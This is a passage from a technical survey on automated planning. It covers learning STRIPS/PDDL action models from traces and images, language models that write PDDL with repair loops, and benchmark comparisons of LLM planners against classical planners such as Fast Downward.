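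SIFT needs every action to list all the objects that its STRIPS schema mentions, including the place a van is leaving. Real logs often leave such objects out. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, work out what a program must observe instead. Their example is an agent that carries packages around a grid.

| What the log contains | What else the program must see |
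|---|---|
| Move from cell to cell, pick up package at cell, drop package at cell | Nothing |
| Move to cell, pick up package, drop | Nothing |
| Up, down, left, right, pick up package, drop | The agent's position and the layout of the grid |
| Up, down, left, right, pick up, drop | Also, which package is in the agent's cell (at most one) |

In the second row, the program first learns that the agent is always in exactly one cell. It can then fill in where each move started and where each package was. Gösgens and colleagues prove that suitable traces for this learning always exist if the agent can return to its starting state from anywhere and the missing pieces don't depend on each other circularly. Unlike Juba and colleagues, they don't say how many traces are needed. Their guarantee also doesn't cover facts that no action changes, so a company would still have to supply the roads.

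### How to score a learned model

Researchers often compare a learned model with the one that produced the traces. *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), for example, reports precision, the share of learned preconditions and effects that are correct, and recall, the share of correct ones that the program learned. Three small errors in the PDDL delivery model, which has 12 preconditions and effects in total, show how misleading these scores can be.

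| Error in the learned model | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load also requires the parcel not to be in the van | 92% | 100% | None; the model works perfectly |
| Unload doesn't require the van at x | 100% | 92% | The planner returns plans that fail |
| Load doesn't put the parcel in the van | 100% | 92% | The van can't deliver any waiting parcel |

The second and third models get the same scores, although one allows impossible deliveries and the other allows almost none. The scores also don't work when a program invents its own predicates, since the names won't match. Cresswell and colleagues therefore compare state graphs, and count two models as equivalent if the graphs have the same shape and the same actions on their arrows. Gösgens and colleagues require both models to accept and reject the same sequences of actions. A more practical test is to run the learned model's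 plans in the true model, as Oswald and colleagues did, or with a real van.

### Learning the symbols too

SAM is given the predicates, so it has only 14 statements to consider in the delivery example. A program that isn't given them must also decide which predicates exist and how many objects each one relates, and many sets of predicates may explain the same data. Even a correct set may be hard to use, because nobody can write the goal "parcel at A" without knowing which invented symbol stands for it. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem in Freecell by describing the goal as a series of actions that would deal the cards into their final places.

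In 2020, Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, who had written the planner HSP, tried to recover the symbols from the state graph. For the delivery task, this graph has 12 points and 22 arrows. Each arrow is marked "drive", "load" or "unload", but there is no information about what the points mean. *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning* (2022) explains that the program searches for the simplest model that generates exactly the same graph, where simple means few schemas and predicates with few arguments. It has learned models of Blocks World and Logistics that also apply to larger tasks. But somebody has to supply the graph, and Gösgens and colleagues describe the method, which relies on a SAT solver, as not scalable.

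Latplan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga introduced in 2017, learns from pairs of images taken before and after an action. A neural network turns each image into a list of true-or-false values. The user gives the initial state and the goal as pictures, and a planner searches for a sequence of changes to these values that leads from one to the other. People can't read the learned values, and the model works only for the set of objects it was trained on. Asai later tried to learn more general schemas from images, but *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded* (2022) notes that the result had 518,400 actions for a Blocks World with three blocks. Bylander's hand-written encoding needs 18 actions for the same number of blocks.

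*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) gets readable schemas from images by using symbols supplied by hand. The program is given only pictures of the states between the first and the last, and no actions. One neural network predicts the atoms in each picture, another predicts which action happened between two pictures, and a third component, ROSAME, learns the preconditions and effects. Errors in the three can reinforce each other. For example, picking up a block from the table looks much like lifting it off another block, and if the program confuses the two actions, it may learn schemas that fit the wrong action labels.

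To correct such errors, the program regularly takes three or four traces and calls an optimisation solver. The solver looks for states, actions and schemas that obey the rules of planning exactly and stay as close as possible to the networks' guesses. The networks then train on the solver's answers. With 2,000 traces per setting, each three to nine steps long, the program recovered the true model without error in all six settings, which included Blocks World, Logistics and the 8-puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, it did so even though it identified only 81 per cent of the actions correctly.

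The pictures were tidy arrangements of handwritten characters or computer drawings, and every trace in a setting had the same objects. Xi and colleagues also gave the program those objects, the complete first and last states, and the names and parameters of all predicates and actions. For the delivery example, a person would still have to write the types, the predicates, and each action's name and parameters, and the program would fill in the preconditions and effects.

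## Language models that write PDDL

The learning programs in the previous section need records of past actions, and most also need a person to name the predicates. A language model can work from a written description instead, and it gives the predicates readable names. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write the PDDL and classical planners such as Fast Downward to find the plan.

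### Goals, problem files and whole domains

How hard this is depends on how much of the PDDL already exists.

| What the language model writes | What it receives | In the delivery example | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Domain file, list of objects, the user's wish | `(parcel-at parcel1 a)` | Dropping a deadline that the domain can't express |
| A problem file | Domain file, description of the situation | Objects, roads, starting positions, goal | Forgetting the road from C to B |
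| A domain file | Description of how deliveries work | Types, predicates, three action schemas | Letting the van unload from a distance |

A goal is usually a few lines long and can use only predicates that the domain file already declares. A problem file also needs a complete initial state. The number of facts in that state grows with the number of objects, and omitting even one, such as the fact that a road connects two towns, can make the task unsolvable.

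To write a domain, the language model has to invent the predicates and work out preconditions that the description omits because people take them for granted. It must also use predicates consistently across actions. If loading a parcel adds "in van" but unloading requires "aboard", the parcel can never be unloaded. An error in an action schema can spoil every task in the domain, not just one task as a wrong goal does.

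### Goals that PDDL can't express

The company Filuta AI uses planners to test video games. Every test needs a new goal, but hundreds of tests share one domain file, and the game supplies the initial state. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) therefore collected 90 goals from the company's employees. More than half came from people who had never written PDDL and hadn't seen the domain files.

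The domains could express 45 of the 90 goals, such as restoring the player's health to the maximum. For the other 45, the right answer was to explain the problem instead of writing a goal. One of these required three headshots in a row, although the domain doesn't model headshots, and another required five tanks without specifying which kind.

Six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, answered between 92 and 96 per cent of the cases correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Only one answer in the study had invalid syntax. Each model wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 wishes that had no correct translation, and these false positives made up about half of all the errors.

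These errors are also the hardest to notice. A dispatcher might want the parcel at A within three hours, but the basic delivery domain can't represent time. A language model that answers `(parcel-at parcel1 a)` has dropped the deadline, and the resulting plan will pass every later check. The prompt led to many more false positives before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. They didn't check the model's explanations, so a refusal counted as correct even if the reason was wrong.

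### GPT-4 and its human correctors

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write problem files for domains that people had already modelled. For a task with five blocks, its first file looked like PDDL but used a made-up predicate and omitted the fact that one block was on the table. When the prompt also included another task from the same domain and its finished problem file, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve.

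The test covered seven domains with 20 tasks each. The system solved no tasks without the example. When given the example, it solved every task in two domains, 85 to 90 per cent in three others, 20 per cent in a domain about building towers, and none in Floortile, where robots paint a floor. Most failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, so the planner found no plan.

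*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write whole domains. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and added any new predicates to a list it could reuse for later actions. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list, because an early action can need a precondition whose predicate was only added for a later one. For instance, once GPT-4 has added the predicate "open" for the action of opening a cupboard, it can make "the cupboard is open" a precondition of taking something out.

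The three finished domains had 41 actions and 59 errors, 53 of them in a household domain with 22 actions. Only three of the 59 were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as letting the robot pick up an object with other things stacked on top of it. Graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors, and GPT-4 corrected all the factual ones after 59 messages in plain English. With the corrected files, Fast Downward solved 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks. The remaining failures came from badly translated goals.

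GPT-4 could also translate its PDDL into English for people who don't know PDDL, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have found the 56 errors. It mainly measured how well GPT-4 follows an expert's corrections.

### Draft, check and repair

Later systems replace the experts with automatic checks, and most of them share the same loop:

1. The language model drafts a file.
2. A parser checks the notation.
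3. A planner looks for a plan.
4. A validator or a second language model checks the plan.
5. The language model receives the errors and edits its draft.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical repair. A problem file for a truck delivery lacks a connection between two places. The file parses, but the planner fails because the truck cannot drive between them. The error message identifies the missing connection, and the language model adds it.

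The same method can also introduce errors. The planner fails in the same way whether the language model forgot a road or the road really is closed. In the second case, a language model revising the description to make the task solvable may invent a road, and the error goes uncaught if the loop ends as soon as a plan exists.

Jiang and colleagues also built NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 solvable problems from 13 domains, with descriptions in English. Results on this benchmark show that the repair loop can add little when the language model is small. Llama 3.1 8B wrote valid syntax in 76 per cent of cases, but the planner's success rate was only 10 per cent. Training on examples raised this rate to 80.1 per cent, and adding the repair loop raised it to 80.7. For GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the success rate, and the loop only brought it back to what it was before training.

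### PDDLCoder: let the language model choose the check

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a set of tools and lets it decide which to use next. The model receives a short description of the domain, the action names and their essential parameters, and a description of one problem. It has to write the PDDL domain and problem files, including all predicates, preconditions and effects.

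Whenever the language model edits a file, VAL's parser checks the new version and rejects the edit if the syntax is wrong. The language model can also run Fast Downward for up to a minute. If the task has no solution, the language model gets a summary of which atoms and actions were reachable. If there is a plan, it can have a second language model review it. The reviewer sees the descriptions and the plan but not the PDDL, so it judges whether the steps make sense, not whether they follow the files. The process ends when the first language model declares the files finished, or after 50 steps.

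The review helps, for example, in Ring and Peg, a test domain where a robot arm has to sort coloured rings onto pegs. The description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another, and language models often leave this precondition out. The planner then produces a plan that moves the lower ring first, and the reviewer can object to it.

Laule and colleagues ran the final plans in a simulation whose rules the system never saw. The test had 106 problems from four domains. The table shows the results with DeepSeek v4 Flash, the best of six freely downloadable language models.

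| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulation | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Without the plan reviewer | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| NL2Plan (2024) | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML-PDDL (2025) | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |

PDDLCoder's success rate was 89.6 per cent, but without the reviewer its rate on Ring and Peg fell from 93 to 40 per cent. Of the two older systems, NL2Plan works through fixed stages and gets feedback on its plan only once, while VML-PDDL writes several candidates and improves the best without running a parser or planner. DeepSeek produced 79 working plans when it wrote them directly, without PDDL, which was more than either older system did. Laule and colleagues had to adapt both older systems and ran each method once per problem, so small differences mean little.

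The loop's success also depends heavily on the language model. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 problems and gpt-oss-120b solved 56, but Llama 4 Scout solved none and produced valid PDDL for only seven. The weakest language models often kept resubmitting the same rejected edit until they ran out of steps.

### Searching for the most useful correction

The system by Oswald and colleagues, whose method of comparing two domains was mentioned in the section on faulty models, uses a trusted version of the domain to produce two kinds of corrective feedback. For plan feedback, VAL replays known good plans in the new domain and reports where they fail. For landmark feedback, the system checks whether the new domain's own plans include the actions that every correct plan must contain.

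The two kinds of feedback catch different faults. Suppose the language model has written the faulty unload action, which works without the van. The correct six-action plan still succeeds, so plan feedback reveals no fault. But the new domain also allows the four-action plan in which the parcel jumps from C to A. That plan omits the drive from C to B, which every correct plan includes, so landmark feedback reports the omission. The language model still has to work out that the fault is in the unload action.

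When there are several possible messages, the system can try each one separately, producing a new version of the domain each time. It then does a best-first search over these domain files, preferring to continue from versions in which few known plans fail.

Oswald and colleagues score a new domain by testing its plans in the trusted domain and the trusted domain's plans in the new one, then averaging the two success rates. If we compare only the shortest plans, the domain with the faulty unload action scores 50 per cent, because the six-action plan works in both domains and the four-action plan works only in the faulty one. A domain that scores 50 per cent may therefore allow every correct plan but also many invalid ones.

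The tests covered eight domains, some of them new, with 20 runs each. GPT-5 mini averaged 54 per cent without feedback and about 71 per cent with both kinds of feedback and search. The number of runs with perfect scores rose from 17 to 34 out of 160. Search didn't always help, and in several domains sending a randomly chosen message worked better.

With both kinds of feedback and search, GPT-5 mini produced at least one perfect domain file for each of the eight domains. Oswald and colleagues call this an important result, but someone without a trusted domain to compare against couldn't tell which of the 20 files were perfect.

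### What counts as correct?

The faulty unload action also shows how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Result for the domain with the faulty unload action |
|---|---|
| Does the file parse? | Yes |
| Does the planner find a plan? | Yes, with four actions |
| Does the plan work in the trusted domain? | No, it fails at "unload at A" |
| Do both domains allow the same plans? | No, the faulty one allows more |

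Many published success rates rely on the second test. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents LLM-DMGR, which looks up the description's nouns and verbs in two digital dictionaries, checks each action separately, and then has planners try one sample problem. Across ten competition domains, planners found plans for 95 per cent of the test problems with DeepSeek v4 Flash and 93 per cent with GPT-5 mini. A single attempt without these steps reached 53 and 71 per cent respectively.

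However, a problem counts as solved if a planner finds a plan in the domain that the language model wrote. The plans weren't tested in the original domain, so a domain that wrongly lets parcels jump between locations could score 100 per cent. The paper also reports that the generated files contained, on average, 97 to 99 per cent of the original preconditions and effects, which makes this less likely. But that measure ignores anything wrong that the language model added, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a domain works. In Barman, about a robot that mixes cocktails, GPT-5 mini's files contained over 90 per cent of the original preconditions and effects, yet planners solved only a third of the problems.

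In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) developed an exact test of whether two problem files describe the same task. Comparing the text isn't enough, because one file may call the van `van1` and another `truck7`. Goals can also differ without changing the task. Adding `(road a b)` to the delivery goal makes no difference, since that road always exists, but adding `(van-at van1 a)` rules out plans that leave the van elsewhere. The program first adds to each goal every atom that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether renaming the objects makes the graphs identical. Adding these atoms efficiently requires special code for each domain, which Zuo and colleagues wrote for three.

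In one test, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's PDDL problem files parsed and 94.4 per cent had a solution, but only 24.8 per cent described the right task.

### Newer language models

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with more recent language models and a repair loop, on samples of up to 60 problems. The domain file was always correct, and the language model wrote only the problem file. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt.

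| Problems | Language model | Parses | Has a plan | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 65% | 27% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Planetarium | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PDDL2.1, with time or numbers | GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 55% | 0% |
| PDDL2.1, with time or numbers | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 7% |

The gap Zuo and colleagues found in 2024 has almost disappeared on Planetarium's three domains. The PDDL2.1 results look much worse, but they come from a stricter test. A file passes only if it has the same objects, facts, numbers and metric as the reference file, though the objects' names may differ. A file can therefore fail the test and still describe the task correctly.

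Results on a third set of problems, about depots, logistics and satellites, suggest that some mismatches are only differences in convention. One worked example raised GPT-5.5's exact matches there from 67 to 98 per cent, but Opus 4.7's only from 61 to 67. On problems involving time and numbers, GPT-5.5 still reached only 13 per cent after seeing an example. Rosa and colleagues found that common errors included missing metrics and incomplete starting values, and these errors can change which plan is best. The figures don't show how many of the other mismatches matter.

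There is no comparable test of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 on whole domains. The broadest benchmark for that, *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is older. It collected 103 domains and gave language models the predicates and a general description of each action, without its preconditions and effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, had F₁ scores (which combine precision and recall) below 60 per cent for both preconditions and effects when it had no chance to correct its files. Most errors were missing preconditions or effects. As with learned models, the score also penalises harmless differences.

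### Less writing, more checking

Writing PDDL has become much easier. In 2023, GPT-4 needed a worked example to write a usable problem file, and even with one it failed on Floortile. Three years later, Opus 4.7 wrote correct problem files for a version of Floortile without an example. PDDLCoder wrote domains from descriptions that contained no predicates, including one for Ring and Peg, which its developers had created for the test. A company with a correct domain file can now leave most goals and problem files to a language model, which removes much of the routine work.

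The case for automating the whole job is weaker, because nearly all the successes depend on something a new user wouldn't have. Oswald and colleagues needed plans from a trusted domain, and Laule and colleagues needed a simulation to distinguish the nine PDDLCoder plans that didn't work from the other 95.

Language models can't yet do this checking reliably. Hu and colleagues compared a language model's judgements of generated actions with those of people and found an agreement of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 decisions by the language model that reviewed problem files in their system, and agreed with 13. It had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. When the reviewer rejects a faithful file, the loop tries to repair it and can introduce errors. On the depot, logistics and satellite problems, repair reduced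 GPT-4.1 mini's exact matches from 67 to 57 per cent. Stronger language models may judge better. PDDLCoder's reviewer clearly helped, but it still missed some faulty plans.

The descriptions in these tests are also easier than real ones. Jiang and colleagues generated theirs from PDDL files with templates. For LLM-DMGR, a language model translated existing domains into English, and the developers checked the result by hand. In both cases, somebody had already decided which facts matter, which Brooks considered the hard part of modelling. A courier's account of the job would include irrelevant details and leave out some facts the planner needs.

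So the difficulty has moved towards checking domains, though this may take less specialised knowledge than writing them. A courier who has never seen PDDL can tell the programmer that the van always has to drive back from C, and the programmer needs only that remark to find the faulty unload action.

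## Language models that plan, compared with classical planners

Language models that write PDDL leave the planning to a program such as Fast Downward. Researchers have also asked language models for the plan directly. Until 2024, these plans were often wrong even for tasks with five blocks. By 2026, the best language model solved about as many large competition-style tasks as the best classical planners, though it needed far more computing power.

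### Small tasks with misleading names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used early test of planning by language models. Each prompt contains the rules of Blocks World in English, one solved task and another task for the model to solve. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL actions, and VAL checks them. The 600 Blocks World tasks have at most five blocks, so even breadth-first search solves them immediately.

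GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of the tasks. Tasks with shorter plans weren't reliably easier for it, as they usually would be for a program that searched for plans. Valmeekam and colleagues then changed the names of the actions and conditions but kept the rules the same. Picking up a block became "attack", putting it down became "succumb", and an empty hand became "harmony". This makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 4 per cent, and to 2 per cent when the names were random strings. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had probably been matching patterns rather than reasoning about the rules.

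In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned such results into a general argument. A language model spends the same time on each word however hard the question is, so they thought it must be recalling something similar from its training text rather than working out the answer. Recall is enough to list what a wedding needs, but not to ensure that a plan somebody will carry out has no step that undoes what a later one requires.

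They also doubted that language models could catch their own mistakes. For an ordinary program, checking a plan is much easier than finding one, but this doesn't help a system that does both by recall. In graph-colouring experiments, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan, outside checkers such as VAL report any errors, and the model tries again. Every plan that passes the checks is valid, but the loop succeeds only if the model eventually generates a valid plan.

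In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that o1-preview solved 98 per cent of the ordinary tasks, 53 per cent of those with the misleading names and 37 per cent of those with random strings as names. It solved only 24 per cent of 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. When they made 100 of the small tasks impossible, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

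It was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred tasks. Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) therefore treated models like o1 as a better but still fallible source of suggestions for the LLM-Modulo loop.

### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's tasks are too small to compare strong planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocks World. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, to reduce the risk that a language model had already seen the answers. In 2026 they added newer language models to the comparison.

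Each language model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. LAMA and two winners from 2023, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The last column gives Gemini's results when random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
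|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
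| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (of 360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks, but its lead over Scorpion Maidu is small enough to be luck. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the normal ones, presumably by chance.

The differences between domains are much larger. Language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. The classical planners were far ahead in Rovers and solved every task in Miconic. Using the best system for each domain would solve 282 tasks, so the two approaches have different strengths.

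Older language models did far worse. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with normal names and none with random ones. Random names still reduced GPT-5's total from 205 to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks with them.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing, although every name was a random string. Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition consistently in Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four domains. Gemini may therefore have used strategies it had met in training. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in the four domains it recognised and by seven in the four it didn't, so recognition can't be the main reason it did so well.

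Some of the plans are very long, such as a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found in Miconic. A single impossible action would have made it invalid. In Blocks World, Gemini often put every block on the table before building the goal stacks, the simple method that Bylander mentioned in 1994.

Each planner ran on one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. But DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory, more than a hundred times the planners' memory limit. The planners might have solved more tasks with comparable hardware, although extra memory and time help little when the number of states grows exponentially.

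### What is left of the argument

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan. The argument about time also fails for models that reason before answering, because they can write more for a harder task. Gemini wrote much more when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues had already objected that step-by-step reasoning changes the original question, but this matters little to somebody who just wants a plan.

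Their advice to check every plan with an outside program has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks. Without VAL or a similar validator, a user couldn't safely tell its valid plans from its invalid ones.

PlanBench has become easy for some newer models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent on four sets of tasks, two of them with disguised names, and did no better when it wrote PDDL for a planner. With a planner, GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent on three of the sets and over 90 per cent on the fourth, but it did much worse alone.

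*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out that counting solved tasks can hide limits in plan quality. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, measured plan quality on a four-by-four board with numbered tiles and one empty square. The language models had to put the tiles in order in as few moves as possible, without tools. They had three attempts at each of 320 boards, whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves.

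| Language model | Attempts that reached the goal | Attempts with a shortest solution | Average extra moves when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 27% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 1% | 19.8 |

On boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra still always reached the goal but took 71 extra moves on average. Cheng and Ling chose boards on which every move of a shortest solution brings a tile closer to its place. These boards are relatively easy for classical search, because if A* used the tiles' total distance from their places as its estimate, it would never have to follow a move that takes a tile further away.

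### Heuristics written in Python

A language model can also write a planning program, which then runs on any number of tasks without the language model. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had the language model write only the planner's heuristic. The prompt contained a domain file, two tasks from that domain and example heuristics for two other domains. The language model wrote 25 Python functions per domain. A greedy best-first search tried each one on 99 training tasks, and the researchers kept the function that solved the most.

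A bad heuristic can slow the search down, but it can't lead to an invalid plan, because the search applies only actions that the PDDL allows. The table shows how many of 720 larger tasks the same simple search solved with each heuristic.

| Heuristic | Planner that ran the search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| FF's estimate | Pyperplan, a slow teaching planner in Python | 243 |
| FF's estimate | Fast Downward, in C++ | 295 |
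| Additive heuristic | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Best earlier method for learning from solved tasks | Fast Downward | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

The experiments cost about $7 in total. The comparison covers heuristics rather than complete planners, since planners such as LAMA add many techniques to this basic search.

A heuristic written for one domain can account for constraints that the delete relaxation ignores. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and picks up spanners, each of which can tighten only one nut. In the delete relaxation, a used spanner stays usable, so FF's estimate doesn't reflect that the worker has walked past too many spanners. DeepSeek's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough. It solved 70 of the 90 tasks, while each standard heuristic solved 30. But DeepSeek's heuristic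 for Floortile solved only 4 tasks, while the additive heuristic solved 14.

The method also works for hierarchical planning, although the results depend heavily on the language model. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), heuristics written by Claude Opus 4.6 and by Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 of 180 tasks, while those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 82.

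### Planners that evolve

In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a planner for each domain, usually one that follows a set procedure instead of searching. In the delivery domain, a first version might fetch parcels one at a time, and a later one might collect several on each trip.

GenePlan improves its programs over ten rounds. It gives GPT-4o some existing programs with their scores and error messages, and prompts it to combine and change them. A program's score is its average plan length on five to ten training tasks, with a large penalty for each failure. After every ten new programs, GenePlan keeps the ten best, old or new.

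The final programs solved all 240 test tasks in eight domains. A plan scored 1 if no tested method found a shorter one, and proportionally less otherwise. GenePlan averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for LAMA with 30 minutes per task. Producing a program took about 11 minutes and cost $1.82 on average, and the program then took half a second per task. GPT-4o had solved only about a third of PlanBench's small Blocks World tasks when it wrote the plans itself.

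GenePlan still depends on meaningful names. When Murray and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "action1", it produced no working program in any domain. It also solved no Sokoban tasks. Sokoban has no simple solution method, and GPT-4o tried to write a search algorithm for it. Fast Downward solved most of the same tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer language models may do better in both cases.

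### Robots without a planning model

GenePlan still needs a PDDL domain file. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents without one on simulated robots, whose plans must also respect geometry, such as whether an arm can reach a block. Coding agents are language models that can run and revise their own programs. They received a description of the task and access to a simulator. Each had a $20 budget to write a control program, which then had to handle 100 new tasks without the language model.

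Planners existed for 16 of the 28 environments. In these, programs written by GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95 per cent of tasks, those by Opus 5 in 82 per cent and those by GPT-5.6 Sol in 56 per cent. The planners succeeded in 47 per cent, although people had written their predicates, actions and motion routines. Where the number of objects varied, Astra's programs needed half a second of computing per task, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

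The agents still had to understand the domain correctly. In one environment, where the robot sorts blocks into bins, Astra's programs chose each block's bin from the block's position in a list. This worked with four blocks but failed on every task with twenty. When the agents could read the simulator's source code, their programs looked up the right bin, and the success rate rose from 43 to 95 per cent. Here the simulator takes the place of the planning model, and someone still has to build it.

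### Proofs, shortest plans and cheap answers

VAL can guarantee that a language model's plan is valid, but if the language model fails to find a valid plan, the user doesn't know whether one exists. A classical planner that searches exhaustively can prove that there is none, given enough time and memory. A security team needs such a proof to show that no series of steps lets an attacker into a network.

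Classical planners can also prove that a plan is the shortest possible. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method using only a language model that can guarantee this. But such proofs can take too long to be useful. In the GenePlan tests, Fast Downward's optimal configuration solved no tasks within 30 minutes in three of the eight domains.

On small tasks, optimal planners are fast enough to produce training data for language models. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used Fast Downward to grade about a million possible steps in planning problems. An impossible action scored 0, and an action that began a shortest plan scored 1. They used these grades to train models that judge each step of a language model's reasoning, and the added data also made those models better at judging mathematics.
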